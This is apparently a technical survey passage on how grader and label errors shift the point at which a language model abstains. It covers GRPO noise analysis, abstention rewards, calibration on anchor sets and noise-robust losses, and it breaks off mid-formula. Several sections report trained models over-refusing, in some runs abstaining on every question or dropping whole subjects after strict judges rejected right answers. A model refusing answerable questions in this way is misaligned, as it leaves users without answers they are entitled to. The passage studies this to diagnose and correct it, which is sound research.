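Unequal errors do less damage when training compares several answers to the same question. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that reinforces answches scoring above their group's average. In their model, the outcome depends on the sign of J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. If J is positive, right answers are accepted more often than wrong ones and gradually replace them, and noise mainly slows this down. If J is negative, wrong answers become dominant. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python code with artificially corrupted verdicts, accuracy on held-out problems rose for positive J and fell for negative J.

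The lenient judge described earlier has J = 0.5 on the hard questions, so its verdicts would still train a model to prefer right answers to wrong ones. They would not teach the model when to abstain, because the average reward for answering depends on η̄. At η = 0.4 and λ = 1, answering actually loses 0.2 points on average, but the judge's verdicts make it look like a gain of 0.4. The tolerance that Rad and colleagues found therefore applies to choosing between answers, but the decision to abstain is as vulnerable to label errors as it is with ready-made labels.

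### Which assumptions fail for a language model?

The consistency results assume a model flexible enough to represent the best rule. A less flexible model may have to fit some questions worse in order to fit others better, and label noise changes that tradeoff. In an example from Menon and colleagues, each question's influence on the learned rule shrinks by the factor 1 − 2f, where f is the flip rate. A question with a 40% flip rate counts a fifth as much as a clean one, so the model may fit the easy questions well and the hard ones poorly. Large language models are probably flexible enough, provided that their internal activity contains some information about how likely they are to be right. This is less certain when developers train only a small set of added weights, as they often do to save memory.

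The upper bound grows with V, so it gives weaker guarantees for more flexible models. A network with billions of weights can memorise every label in a set of a few thousand questions, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Even simpler settings require a lot of data. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) establishes the best possible rate at which excess error falls as labels are added, under a standard condition that limits how many cases lie near the boundary. Halving the excess error takes between two and four times as many labels, and closer to four when more cases are borderline. The theory assumes a class of rules of fixed complexity, which does not usefully describe a fine-tuned language model.

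Zhu and colleagues saw the effect of memorisation on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using a set of human labels of which 40% were wrong. Without correcting for the noise, they fitted a linear classifier to the fixed internal features of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. This reached 91.1% accuracy on clean test labels. When they fine-tuned the whole network on the same labels, again ignoring the noise, accuracy fell to 67.4%. With correct training labels, fine-tuning did better, reaching 98.2% compared with 96.1% for the linear classifier.

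Language models show a similar weakness. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) randomly flipped labels in a set of reviews marked as positive or negative. This is uniform noise below one half, so the best classifier stays the same. Yet with 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 94.1% to 85.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With 20% flipped, both stayed above 90%. The figures are rough, since the Llama model did slightly better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none. But the drop at 40% must come from limited data and the way the models train, because each label was still more likely to be right than wrong.

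Image benchmarks also make noise look less harmful than it is for honesty labels. With ten classes, wrong labels can be spread over nine alternatives, so the true class may still be the most common label when far more than half are wrong. An honesty label has only two values, so the correct one is no longer the more common once half are wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with 80% of the labels replaced at random by wrong ones, and it reached 91% accuracy. Its accuracy collapsed only when 90% were replaced. In a simulation with two classes, accuracy was 89% when 40% of the labels were flipped and 12% when 60% were flipped.

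The theorems also assume that each label is an independent draw. When one judge labels the whole set, its errors are linked, because a single false belief affects every question that depends on it. Suppose a judge is wrong on 30% of hard questions. If it errs at random, each question has a relative signal strength of 0.4, and enough labels will reveal the right rule. If it always errs on the same 30%, the signal is zero on those questions and perfect on the rest. Both cases have the same error rate, but more labels cannot remove the error in the second. *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends such bounds to deep networks and allows some dependence between examples by dividing the data into blocks treated as independent. This suits data in which the dependence fades along a sequence, but a judge's false belief does not fade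 from one question to the next.

For a fine-tuned language model, the flexibility assumption is the most likely to hold. It is doubtful that data will be plentiful, and independence fails whenever one judge or answer key supplies all the labels. Formatting failures and lenient judges also make equal flip rates in both directions unlikely.

### What extra information changes

A minimax guarantee concerns the worst problem in a class. It assumes that the learner has only the noisy labels and knows nothing about how they arose. Anything that rules out some of the problems in the class can improve the guarantee. Im and Grigas conclude that learning under unrestricted noise needs either clean samples or stronger assumptions.

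A little extra information can distinguish the two situations. If a developer knows that the judge's only fault is rejecting right answers, perhaps because a strict string comparison produced the labels, then the model must be right two-thirds of the time and should answer. Without that knowledge, the developer can draw eleven fresh answers to a question of that kind and have an expert check them. The majority verdict would identify the situation correctly 88% of the time, which no number of the original labels could do.

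DINOv2's features are extra information too, because the network learned them from images without seeing any noisy labels. A pretrained language model also starts fine-tuning with knowledge that its supervisor did not provide. A remedy for label noise can therefore beat plain training either by adding such information or by keeping a flexible network from memorising errors that a simpler learner would have averaged away.

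## How do label errors move the point at which a model abstains?

A threshold of one half is right only when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. Medical advice calls for a higher threshold, and a trivia game may call for a lower one. Label errors that are equally frequent in both directions don't change a threshold of one half, but they shift every other threshold. A model can therefore abstain too often or too rarely even if it learns its flawed labels perfectly.

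### The abstention rule

Suppose a right answer earns r points, a wrong answer w and an abstention c. Answering a question with correctness probability η earns η·r + (1 − η)·w on average, which is more than c when

η > (c − w) / (r − w).

Reinforced Hesitation's rewards put the abstention threshold at t = λ/(1 + λ). Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer put it at 0.5, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −1. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the second scheme, a common one, fixes the threshold at 0.5 for every question. The paper's own method rewards abstaining more on questions the model mostly fails and less on questions it mostly gets right. This strengthens the incentive to abstain on the former and to answer the latter, but leaves the threshold at 0.5.

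Researchers usually credit this idea to C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper on pattern recognition formalised the tradeoff between errors and rejections. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of d, a classifier should reject an input when its most probable label has a probability below 1 − d. With a penalty of λ, a wrong answer scores 1 + λ points less than a right one, and an abstention scores 1 point less. So d is 1/(1 + λ), and Chow's cut-off is again λ/(1 + λ).

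A model trained on flawed labels learns the noisy probability η̄ rather than η, and answers when η̄ exceeds t.

### How far the threshold moves

Menon and colleagues prove that if a question's flip rate f is the same in both directions, η exceeds t exactly when η̄ exceeds t + f·(1 − 2t). Solving for η shows what a model really does when it compares η̄ with t. It answers when η exceeds

(t − f) / (1 − 2f).

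If λ = 3, then t = 0.75. If 20% of labels are flipped regardless of the question, the model's effective threshold rises to 0.55/0.6, or about 0.92. Answering a question with η = 0.85 would earn 0.4 points on average, so the model should answer it. But only 71% of the labels on such questions favour answering, which is below the 75% required, so the model abstains.

Noise concentrated at the boundary moves this threshold less. Suppose the flip rate is 0.6 × (1 − η) for η above one half, so it is 30% at the boundary, 15% at η = 0.75 and 6% at η = 0.9. Then η̄ = 1.2η² − 0.8η + 0.6, which reaches 0.75 when η is about 0.82. The threshold moves by 0.07 rather than 0.17 because the questions above it have cleaner labels.

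A judge may err mainly in one direction. If it rejects a share ρ₊ of right answers and accepts a share ρ₋ of wrong ones, the effective threshold is

(t − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

A lenient judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers and makes no other mistakes lowers the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.69. The model will then answer a question with η = 0.7 and lose 0.2 points on average. A strict judge that rejects 20% of right answers raises the threshold to about 0.94.

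Uniform label errors can make a model either more or less cautious. With λ = 1/3, the right threshold is 0.25, and a uniform 20% flip rate lowers it to about 0.08. The model will then answer questions that it gets right only one time in ten. Uniform errors pull every η̄ towards one half, which raises the effective threshold if the right threshold is above one half and lowers it if the right threshold is below.

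| Label errors | Right threshold | Effective threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% flips on every question | 0.75 | 0.92 | over-refusal |
| Flips concentrated near the boundary | 0.75 | 0.82 | over-refusal |
| Judge rejects 20% of right answers | 0.75 | 0.94 | over-refusal |
| Judge accepts 20% of wrong answers | 0.75 | 0.69 | more wrong answers |
| 20% flips on every question | 0.25 | 0.08 | more wrong answers |

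The two kinds of error can also cancel. Setting the effective threshold equal to t gives ρ₋ = λρ₊, so the threshold does not change if the judge accepts wrong answers λ times as often as it rejects right ones. With λ = 3, a judge that accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones leaves the threshold at 0.75. If the two rates are swapped, the threshold rises to about 0.88. The effective threshold therefore depends on both error rates, and a judge's overall accuracy is not enough to predict it.

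False rejections do more harm as λ grows. Even on a question that the model always gets right, η̄ cannot exceed 1 − ρ₊, so once ρ₊ reaches 1/(1 + λ), the best response to the labels is to abstain on everything. This happens at a false-rejection rate of 50% when λ is 1, 25% when it is 3, about 9% when it is 10 and under 5% when it is 20. A string comparison that rejects 15% of right answers therefore only moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.59 at λ = 1, but leads the model to abstain on everything at λ = 10. The boundary-concentrated noise in the example does not have this effect, because its flip rate falls to zero on well-known questions. At λ = 10, it raises the threshold only from 0.91 to 0.94.

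### Abstention rewards with exact checkers

Reinforcement learning can move the abstention threshold even without label errors, so results with reliable checkers are a useful baseline. Merely stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt has little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, but the models still almost never abstained on school mathematics problems.

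Training had a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying, and a program checked each answer against the known solution. Without a penalty, the model answered almost every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty λ between 1 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on roughly 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones. With λ = 20, it abstained on every puzzle even though the checker was exact, so blanket abstention does not prove that the labels are bad.

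The threshold also moved during training. With λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but on about 10% by step 300. A developer who stopped training early might have blamed the labels for over-refusal that more training would have fixed.

Some models do not recover in this way. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for success, c for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error, so the fallback scores better on average when the chance of success is below c. They tested mazes, mathematics problems and Minesweeper, where a program can check the outcome. In the maze, a model trained with one standard reinforcement learning method almost stopped using the fallback at c = 0.1 and always used it at every tested value from 0.3 upwards.

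Early in training the model rarely succeeds, so falling back is the better choice. But once it nearly always falls back, it makes too few attempts to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks in proportion to the probability left on the other outcomes. A checker that wrongly rejected successes would make the model more likely to get stuck falling back, because the model's early success rate would look even lower.

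Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log(1 − P(error)).

Suppose the model succeeds with probability η whenever it attempts a given question. This objective is highest if the model always attempts questions with η of at least c, and attempts the others with probability (1 − c)/(1 − η). With c = 0.8 and η = 0.2, it would attempt the question one time in four, so it would keep practising hard questions.

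The gradual rule should also soften the effect of label errors. With c = 0.75 and 20% uniform noise, a question with η = 0.85 has η̄ = 0.71. The model always abstains on this question under the ordinary rule, but attempts it 86% of the time under the gradual rule. However, the gradual rule leads to more wrong answers on questions the model seldom gets right. These results are calculated from the objective rather than measured, because Arora and colleagues did not add errors to their checkers.

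With exact checking, a 4-billion-parameter model told to be optimistic (c = 0) gave wrong answers to 79.1% of problems on AIME, a mathematics competition. When told to be careful (c = 0.8), it gave wrong answers to 8.9%, and its success rate was only 3.1 points lower. In Minesweeper, also with exact checking, a fallback reward of 0.5 reduced errors from 17.0% to 6.0% and increased successes from 67.4% to 77.4%.

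### Abstention rewards with fallible graders

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on flawed verdicts. In 814 training runs, Yue and Vance trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so a model should have answered when its chance of being right was above one half and abstained when it was below. Some runs graded answers with an answer key, and others with a language model judge that estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Raising the probability required for an answer to count as correct made the judge stricter.

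The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people, places and works, with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. Yue and Vance measured the judge's error rates and the trained model's behaviour. The effective thresholds are calculated from the formula above, assuming each error rate is the same on every question.

| Judge's setting | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Effective threshold | Model abstained | Model answered wrongly |
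|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 13% | 49% | 0.03 | 1% | 18% |
| Accepts as many answers as the key | 26% | 18% | 0.57 | 26% | 6% |
| Accepts 50% of answers | 42% | 6% | 0.85 | 48% | 2% |
| Accepts 35% of answers | 56% | 2% | above 1 | 61% | under 1% |

For comparison, the model trained with the answer key abstained on 10% of questions and answered 11% wrongly. Abstention rises with the effective threshold, as the theory predicts. In the last row, the formula predicts that the model will abstain on every question, but it answered 39% of them. The judge's rejections were uneven, and the model kept answering the kinds of question that the judge usually accepted. Average error rates predict the direction of the shift, but not which questions the model will stop answering.

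Grading against an answer key can also introduce label errors. On NQ-open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, Yue and Vance's string comparison rejected 37–39% of right answers. This would raise an abstention threshold of 0.5 to about 0.81. The Llama model trained with that key abstained on 70% of new questions and scored slightly below the untrained model. In four of six runs, the Qwen model ended up answering "I don't know" to everything.

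In principle, a developer who knows the error rates can compensate by changing the reward. For the lenient judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers, raising λ from 3 to 4 brings the effective threshold back to 0.75. Yue and Vance tried something similar with the default judge, increasing the reward for abstaining to 0.85. The Qwen model then abstained on 17% of questions and answered 33% wrongly, compared with 38% and 16% when it was trained with the answer key and the same reward. A likely reason is that the judge repeats its mistakes. If it accepts a particular wrong answer every time, η̄ is 1 for a model that always gives that answer, and no penalty can make abstaining earn more reward than answering.

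Raising the penalty for wrong answers sometimes barely changes how often a model abstains. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where τ was a threshold stated in the prompt. They graded answers by exact string match. Raising τ from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered by only 2.0 percentage points. In a control where the reward ignored the stated threshold, the reduction was 2.2 points.

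This is partly because such training compares each response only with others to the same question. If all of them are attempts to answer, changing τ shifts every reward by the same amount and leaves the comparison unchanged. The penalty can therefore teach abstention only on questions that the model sometimes answers and sometimes abstains from. Results also varied between training runs, so the experiment does not show that any of the tested changes to the reinforcement learning reliably helped.

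### Resetting the threshold

If η̄ still rises with η, the questions are in the right order and only the cut-off is wrong. For λ = 3, the cut-off on η̄ should be 0.65 under uniform 20% noise, about 0.68 under the boundary-concentrated noise and 0.80 with the lenient judge. A developer can find the right cut-off without knowing the flip rates. They can score the model's answers on a clean anchor set, which is a small set of questions with carefully verified labels, then try each possible cut-off and keep the one that earns the most points.

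Terven and colleagues asked the original model whether each of its own answers was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as a score. These scores were far too high. At the two test thresholds, the system answered 71% of TriviaQA questions on average and got 36% of those wrong. After they used 500 other questions to fit a curve that converts scores to probabilities, the system answered 20% and got 23% of those wrong. The average reward rose from −0.075 to 0.024, where always abstaining earns zero. The curve didn't change the order of the answers, so the whole gain came from moving the cut-off.

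However, the same string match had graded their calibration set, so that set contained label errors too. In an audit of 150 responses, they found 40 right answers that the match had rejected and no wrong ones that it had accepted. They had not sampled at random, so these figures give no overall error rate. If a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, a cut-off that seems to give 75% accuracy really gives 83%. An anchor set needs better labels than the training set, or it will hide the shift in the abstention point.

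The anchor questions also have to resemble the questions the model will be asked. When Terven and colleagues applied the TriviaQA curve to NQ-Open without refitting it, 64% of the released answers were wrong and the average reward was −0.031, worse than always abstaining.

A few dozen anchors are seldom enough to set the cut-off accurately. Even with 100 anchors that score close to the cut-off, the standard error of the measured accuracy at t = 0.75 is about 4 percentage points, and most anchors in a random set will score further away. Yue and Vance tested this with a grader based on agreement, much like An and Xu's reward. The grader drew 32 answers from the untrained model and rewarded the most common one if at least 20 agreed. For the Qwen model on TriviaQA, 20 was too low, because answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 samples agreed. The trained model answered too often and scored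 3.4 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than a model trained with the answer key. Raising the cut-off to 27 removed the deficit. But estimates of the right cut-off from 100 labelled questions centred on 25 and mostly ranged from 15 to 31.

Resetting the point at which a model abstains also requires a confidence score to which a cut-off can be applied. A model trained to say "I don't know" normally returns only an answer or an abstention. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that retraining such a model with different abstention rewards barely changed how many questions it answered. They instead trained a model only for accuracy, with a language model judging its answers, and used a separate confidence score to decide which answers to release. The developer of such a system can change the cut-off at any time without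 retraining. When the two systems answered the same number of questions, the second system's error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average, though it was lower in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

No single cut-off helps when label errors have changed the order of the questions. In one of Yue and Vance's experiments, the strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of the Llama model's twelve right answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, the model refused 98% of the other former-state capitals it had known, but only 1% of the present-day ones. Lowering the cut-off enough to bring those capitals back could also let in many doubtful answers on other subjects. A separate cut-off for former states would work only if the developer had thought to include enough of them among the anchors.

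## Do noise-robust losses help when the errors depend on the question?

A developer can use a noise-robust loss to try to keep the model from learning the errors, instead of resetting the cut-off after training. Such a loss changes the training objective, the formula that scores each prediction against its label. It is easy to try because the data, the model and the supervisor stay the same. But researchers designed most of these losses for uniform noise, and many work by reducing the influence of any label to which the model assigns a low probability. That helps less near the knowledge boundary, where the model may assign both labels about the same probability.

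### Why cross-entropy fits wrong labels

The standard objective for classifiers and language models is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training label. The gradient determines how strongly an example changes the model, and it contains the factor 1/p. This factor is 10 at p = 0.1 and 1.1 at p = 0.9, so training gives more weight to examples whose labels have low probability under the model.

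This emphasis is useful when labels are correct, because it falls on examples the model has yet to learn, but it also leads the model to memorise wrong labels. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, saw this on CIFAR-10 after replacing some labels at random. A network trained with cross-entropy first learned patterns that held for clean test images, then overfitted strongly to the wrong labels.

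### Symmetric losses

A loss is symmetric if its values for all the possible labels add up to a constant, whatever the model predicts. The standard example is mean absolute error, which is 1 − p up to a constant factor, where p is the probability the model gives to the label. With two labels, its values are 1 − p and p, which always add up to 1. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its two values add up to 1.39 when the model is undecided and 4.6 when it gives one label a probability of 0.99, and the sum has no upper limit.

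Suppose L is the loss on the right label, C the constant and f the flip rate. The loss on the wrong label is C − L, so the average loss on noisy labels is

(1 − f)·L + f·(C − L) = (1 − 2f)·L + f·C.

If f is below one half and the same for every question, noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the model that does best on the noisy labels also does best on clean ones. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) proved this for any number of labels in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general way to make other losses symmetric, and also relies on the guarantee for uniform noise.

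When the flip rate f varies across questions, the noise multiplies each question's loss by 1 − 2f, so the noisiest questions count least. Ghosh and colleagues show that symmetric losses still work if some model could reach zero loss on clean labels. That condition fails at the knowledge boundary when labels come from single samples. For a question with η = 0.6, 40% of the labels are "abstain" even if every verdict is correct, so no model can fit them all.

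Without that condition, they prove only that the clean loss of the learned model is at most ρ/(1 − 2fmax), where ρ is the lowest achievable clean loss and fmax is the highest flip rate. If a fifth of the questions have η = 0.6 and the model's answers to the rest are always right or always wrong, ρ is 0.08. If the highest flip rate is 40%, the bound is 0.40, which is little better than the 0.50 expected from a coin toss. Even so, *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) identified no other family of losses that has a guarantee for this kind of varying noise without needing an estimate of the noise at each input.

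The bound is pessimistic for a flexible model with plenty of data. But consistency theory shows that if errors are equally likely in both directions, ordinary cross-entropy would also lead such a model to put its probability on the correct side of one half. So symmetric losses can help mainly by slowing memorisation, and mean absolute error slows other learning too. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network with each loss on clean labels from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Cross-entropy reached 39.9% accuracy after 7 passes through the data, whereas mean absolute error never exceeded 38.3% in 2,000 passes.

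### The lost confidence score

Mean absolute error also removes the confidence score that a developer needs in order to choose a threshold. If a share η̄ of the labels on a question are "answer" and the model gives "answer" the probability p, the average loss is

η̄·(1 − p) + (1 − η̄)·p = η̄ − (2η̄ − 1)·p.

This is linear in p and lowest at p = 1 whenever η̄ is above one half. The model that minimizes it therefore gives a probability of 1 to a question with η̄ = 0.55 and to one with η̄ = 0.99. With a penalty λ of 3, it should answer only the second, but both have the same score.

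Cross-entropy is a strictly proper loss, so its best fit is the true frequency of the labels. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* contrasts proper losses, which learn the noisy probabilities, with robust losses, which aim for a best fit that the noise does not change. For abstention, a noisy probability is often more useful, because a developer with a clean anchor set can correct a score that the noise has shifted but cannot recover differences between questions that all score 1.

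### Generalized cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise, generalized cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

Generalized cross-entropy becomes cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and mean absolute error at q = 1. Its gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by p^q, where p is the probability the model gives the label. At the usual setting of q = 0.7, this weight is 0.20 when p = 0.1 and 0.93 when p = 0.9, so labels that the model finds improbable have much less influence than under cross-entropy.

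The table shows how strongly one example moves a two-label model, measured by the gradient with respect to the log-odds of the given label. This equals p(1 − p) times the gradient with respect to p.

| Probability of the given label | Cross-entropy | Generalized, q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
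| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Suppose a strict string match wrongly labels a question "abstain" when the model knows the answer well, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.1. Generalized cross-entropy reduces the label's influence on training, as intended. But if the model is overconfident about the capitals of former states, it may also give a correct "abstain" label a probability of 0.1. The loss reduces that label's influence just as much, although it is one of the most valuable labels in the set.

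On a question where the model is undecided, either label keeps 62% of its usual influence. Boundary-concentrated noise puts most of the errors on such questions if the model's uncertainty about the label matches its uncertainty about the answer. Under both robust losses in the table, labels have the most influence at or near p = 0.5, whereas under cross-entropy the labels that the model rejects have the most. The robust losses therefore give undecided questions a larger share of the total influence than cross-entropy does.

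The loss can also make it hard for a model to learn the reply "I don't know". A model that has never learned to abstain may give this reply a probability of 0.001. If the loss treats the reply as a single choice, the weight at q = 0.7 is 0.008, so correct abstention labels have almost no effect at first. Starting with ordinary cross-entropy would avoid this, but the model would also learn some of the errors.

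Zhang and Sabuncu's results depend on the kind of noise. With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, generalized cross-entropy raised accuracy from 81.9% to 87.1%. When they instead flipped 40% of labels in certain classes to similar ones, such as cats to dogs, the loss lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 76.7%. They suggest that the network became confident in wrong labels when the classes were alike. In their view, the loss works well when the model's probabilities separate correct labels from wrong ones, which is least likely on borderline questions.

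They also tested a truncated version that gives no weight to labels the model assigns a probability below 0.5. This reached 82.3% on the similar-class noise. With only two labels, however, it would ignore every label that differs from the model's prediction, so training could do little except reinforce its existing predictions.

### How generalized cross-entropy moves the threshold

Generalized cross-entropy keeps a confidence score, but exaggerates it. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, derive the relationship between label frequencies and the probabilities that fit them best. For two labels it is

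p/(1 − p) = (η̄/(1 − η̄))^(1/(1 − q)).

At q = 0.7 the exponent is 3.33, so a frequency of 0.6 becomes a probability of 0.79, and 0.75 becomes 0.975. A developer who applies a cut-off of 0.75 to these probabilities will release answers to questions for which as few as 58% of the labels were "answer".

Generalized cross-entropy can turn the over-refusal caused by label noise into too many wrong answers. With λ = 3 and a uniform 20% flip rate, the right threshold for answering is η = 0.75. As calculated earlier, a model trained with cross-entropy answers only when η exceeds 0.92. By the same calculation, one trained with generalized cross-entropy answers whenever η exceeds 0.64. It therefore answers at η = 0.65, where each answer loses 0.4 points on average.

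The distortion is reversible in theory because it keeps the questions in the same order. A developer can divide the log-odds by 3.33 or choose a new cut-off on a clean anchor set. The anchor set is safer because real networks do not reach the ideal fit. A developer who wants a threshold of one half needs neither correction, since the formula leaves that threshold unchanged.

Bondugula and colleagues measured calibration error after training on images with 40% uniform label noise. On CIFAR-10, the error was 25.3% with cross-entropy and 13.0% with generalized cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy had the lower error, 6.1% compared with 37.2%. Their version of generalized cross-entropy, which changes how the network turns scores into probabilities, reduced the 37.2% to 23.5% and slightly improved accuracy.

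The improvement on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to honesty labels. Most photographs have one clear class, so uncertainty in their labels is largely noise, and exaggerating the probabilities partly corrects for that noise. At the knowledge boundary, some of the uncertainty is real. A question with η = 0.95 and 20% flips has η̄ = 0.77, and so does a question with η = 0.77 and no flips. Generalized cross-entropy gives both questions a probability of about 0.98, which is too high for the second question.

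### Correction by a transition matrix

A transition matrix lists the probability that each true label turns into each noisy one. For honesty labels, the only unknowns are the supervisor's error rates on right answers (ρ₊) and wrong ones (ρ₋). In forward correction, the model predicts a probability p that its answer is right. The training program substitutes p for η in the earlier formula for η̄ to get the expected frequency of the label "answer", then applies cross-entropy to that value. If the two rates are correct and the same for every question, the best fit is p = η, so the method corrects the threshold for every λ. Suppose a judge rejects 20% of right answers and makes no other mistakes. A question with η = 0.75 gets the label "answer" 60% of the time, and the corrected model recovers 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

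One matrix cannot describe boundary-concentrated noise. In the earlier example, the flip rate is 0.6 × (1 − η) for η above one half. A matrix with an average flip rate of 15% gives the right correction at η = 0.75, where the flip rate is also 15%. At η = 0.85 the flip rate is only 9%, so the model corrects too much and gives a probability of 0.91 instead of 0.85. At η = 0.65 the flip rate is 21%, so it corrects too little and gives 0.62 instead of 0.65.

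With λ = 9, the right threshold is 0.9. Ordinary cross-entropy raises it to about 0.93, which makes the model slightly too cautious. The single matrix lowers it to about 0.84, so the model answers at η = 0.85, where an answer loses half a point on average. A correction based on the true average can therefore do more harm than no correction.

A matrix for each subject or difficulty level would fit better, but each needs its own verified questions, and small sets give rough estimates. Correcting with a poor estimate can reduce accuracy. Zhang and Sabuncu compared forward correction with plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 under 40% class-conditional noise. Using the true matrix raised accuracy from 42.7% to 70.8%, while using an estimated one lowered it to 34.4%. That result overstates the difficulty for honesty labels, because their two error rates are much easier to estimate than the 9,900 in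 the CIFAR-100 matrix.

They also point out that forward correction does nothing for a network that memorises every label. If each question has one label and most labels are correct, the corrected loss is lowest when the model gives each question's label a probability of 1, as with ordinary cross-entropy.

### CORES and clipped scores

Cheng and colleagues designed the loss CORES in 2021 for instance-dependent noise. It is the cross-entropy on the given label minus β times the average cross-entropy over all labels, weighted by how often each label appears in the training set. When labels are evenly split, that average is lowest for a prediction that gives every label equal probability, so subtracting it rewards confident predictions.

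The formula has a simple consequence for honesty labels. If half of all the labels are "answer", the best fit for a question is

p = (η̄ − β/2)/(1 − β),

as long as η̄ lies between β/2 and 1 − β/2. Outside that range the model moves towards complete certainty. This is exactly the forward correction for a uniform flip rate of β/2. CORES can choose the right side of one half when the noise varies, but its confidence scores have the same fault as a single matrix. With β = 0.3, they give the threshold of 0.84 in the example above.

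Wei, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction*, compared these losses on photographs. In one test they mislabelled 40% of the images, using a neural network's prediction errors to generate instance-dependent errors. In another they used real human labels. They also tried limiting the overall size of the network's scores, which bounds the cross-entropy on any label. The table shows accuracy in percent on clean test labels.

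| Loss | CIFAR-10, generated errors | CIFAR-100, generated errors | CIFAR-10, human labels | CIFAR-100, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.3 | 52.5 | 72.9 | 55.7 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 87.6 | 27.5 | 81.4 | 49.5 |
| CORES | 86.7 | 59.9 | 82.3 | 56.5 |
| Cross-entropy with clipped scores | 86.7 | 66.2 | 82.1 | 58.6 |

Robust losses can help with errors that depend on the input. Three of them gained 18 to 19 points on the generated errors in CIFAR-10, although mean absolute error did worse than cross-entropy there, at 53.9%. On CIFAR-100, generalized cross-entropy was only about half as accurate as cross-entropy. With a hundred classes, an untrained network gives the right label a probability of about 0.01, and the loss then gives nearly every example very little weight. A model that hasn't been trained to say "I don't know" would similarly give that answer a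 low probability, so the loss would give little weight to the examples that teach it. The gains on human labels, which are the more realistic test, were smaller, and on CIFAR-100 none exceeded 3 points.

These tests measure whether the model's top choice is correct and do not involve abstention. Clipping could prevent a model from meeting a high threshold. If the vector of two scores is limited to a length of 1, the model cannot give either label a probability above about 0.80, so with a cut-off of 0.9 it would abstain on every question. The developer would again have to choose the cut-off from the clipped scores.

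### The deep abstaining classifier

Thulasidasan and colleagues used abstention itself as a defence against label noise in their deep abstaining classifier of 2019. They gave a classifier one extra output, which lets it avoid most of the loss on examples whose labels it cannot predict. If d is the probability of this output and c is the cross-entropy among the ordinary labels, the loss is

(1 − d)·c + α·log(1/(1 − d)).

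The first term falls as d rises, and the second penalizes abstention at a rate set by α. For a fixed c, the loss is lowest at d = 1 − α/c if c > α, and at d = 0 otherwise. The classifier therefore abstains where labels remain hard to predict, and the developer can remove those examples before training again.

With honesty labels, the extra output would mean that the labels do not settle whether the model should answer, whereas "I don't know" is one of the two ordinary labels. With α = 0.5, the probability d on the extra output that minimizes the loss is 0.28 for questions whose labels are evenly split and zero for those where 90% of the labels agree. The extra output would therefore reduce the influence of boundary questions, whether their labels disagree because of bad verdicts or because η is near one half.

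This defence fails against systematic errors. If a judge always accepts a false answer about medieval law, the labels on that subject are perfectly predictable. The cross-entropy c can then fall to zero, so abstaining would not lower the loss, and the classifier learns the error.

### The confidence loss in language models

When the supervisor is a weaker language model, the student may already have better information than the labels contain. Burns and colleagues tried to exploit this with an auxiliary confidence loss:

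(1 − α)·CE(f, f_w) + α·CE(f, f̂).

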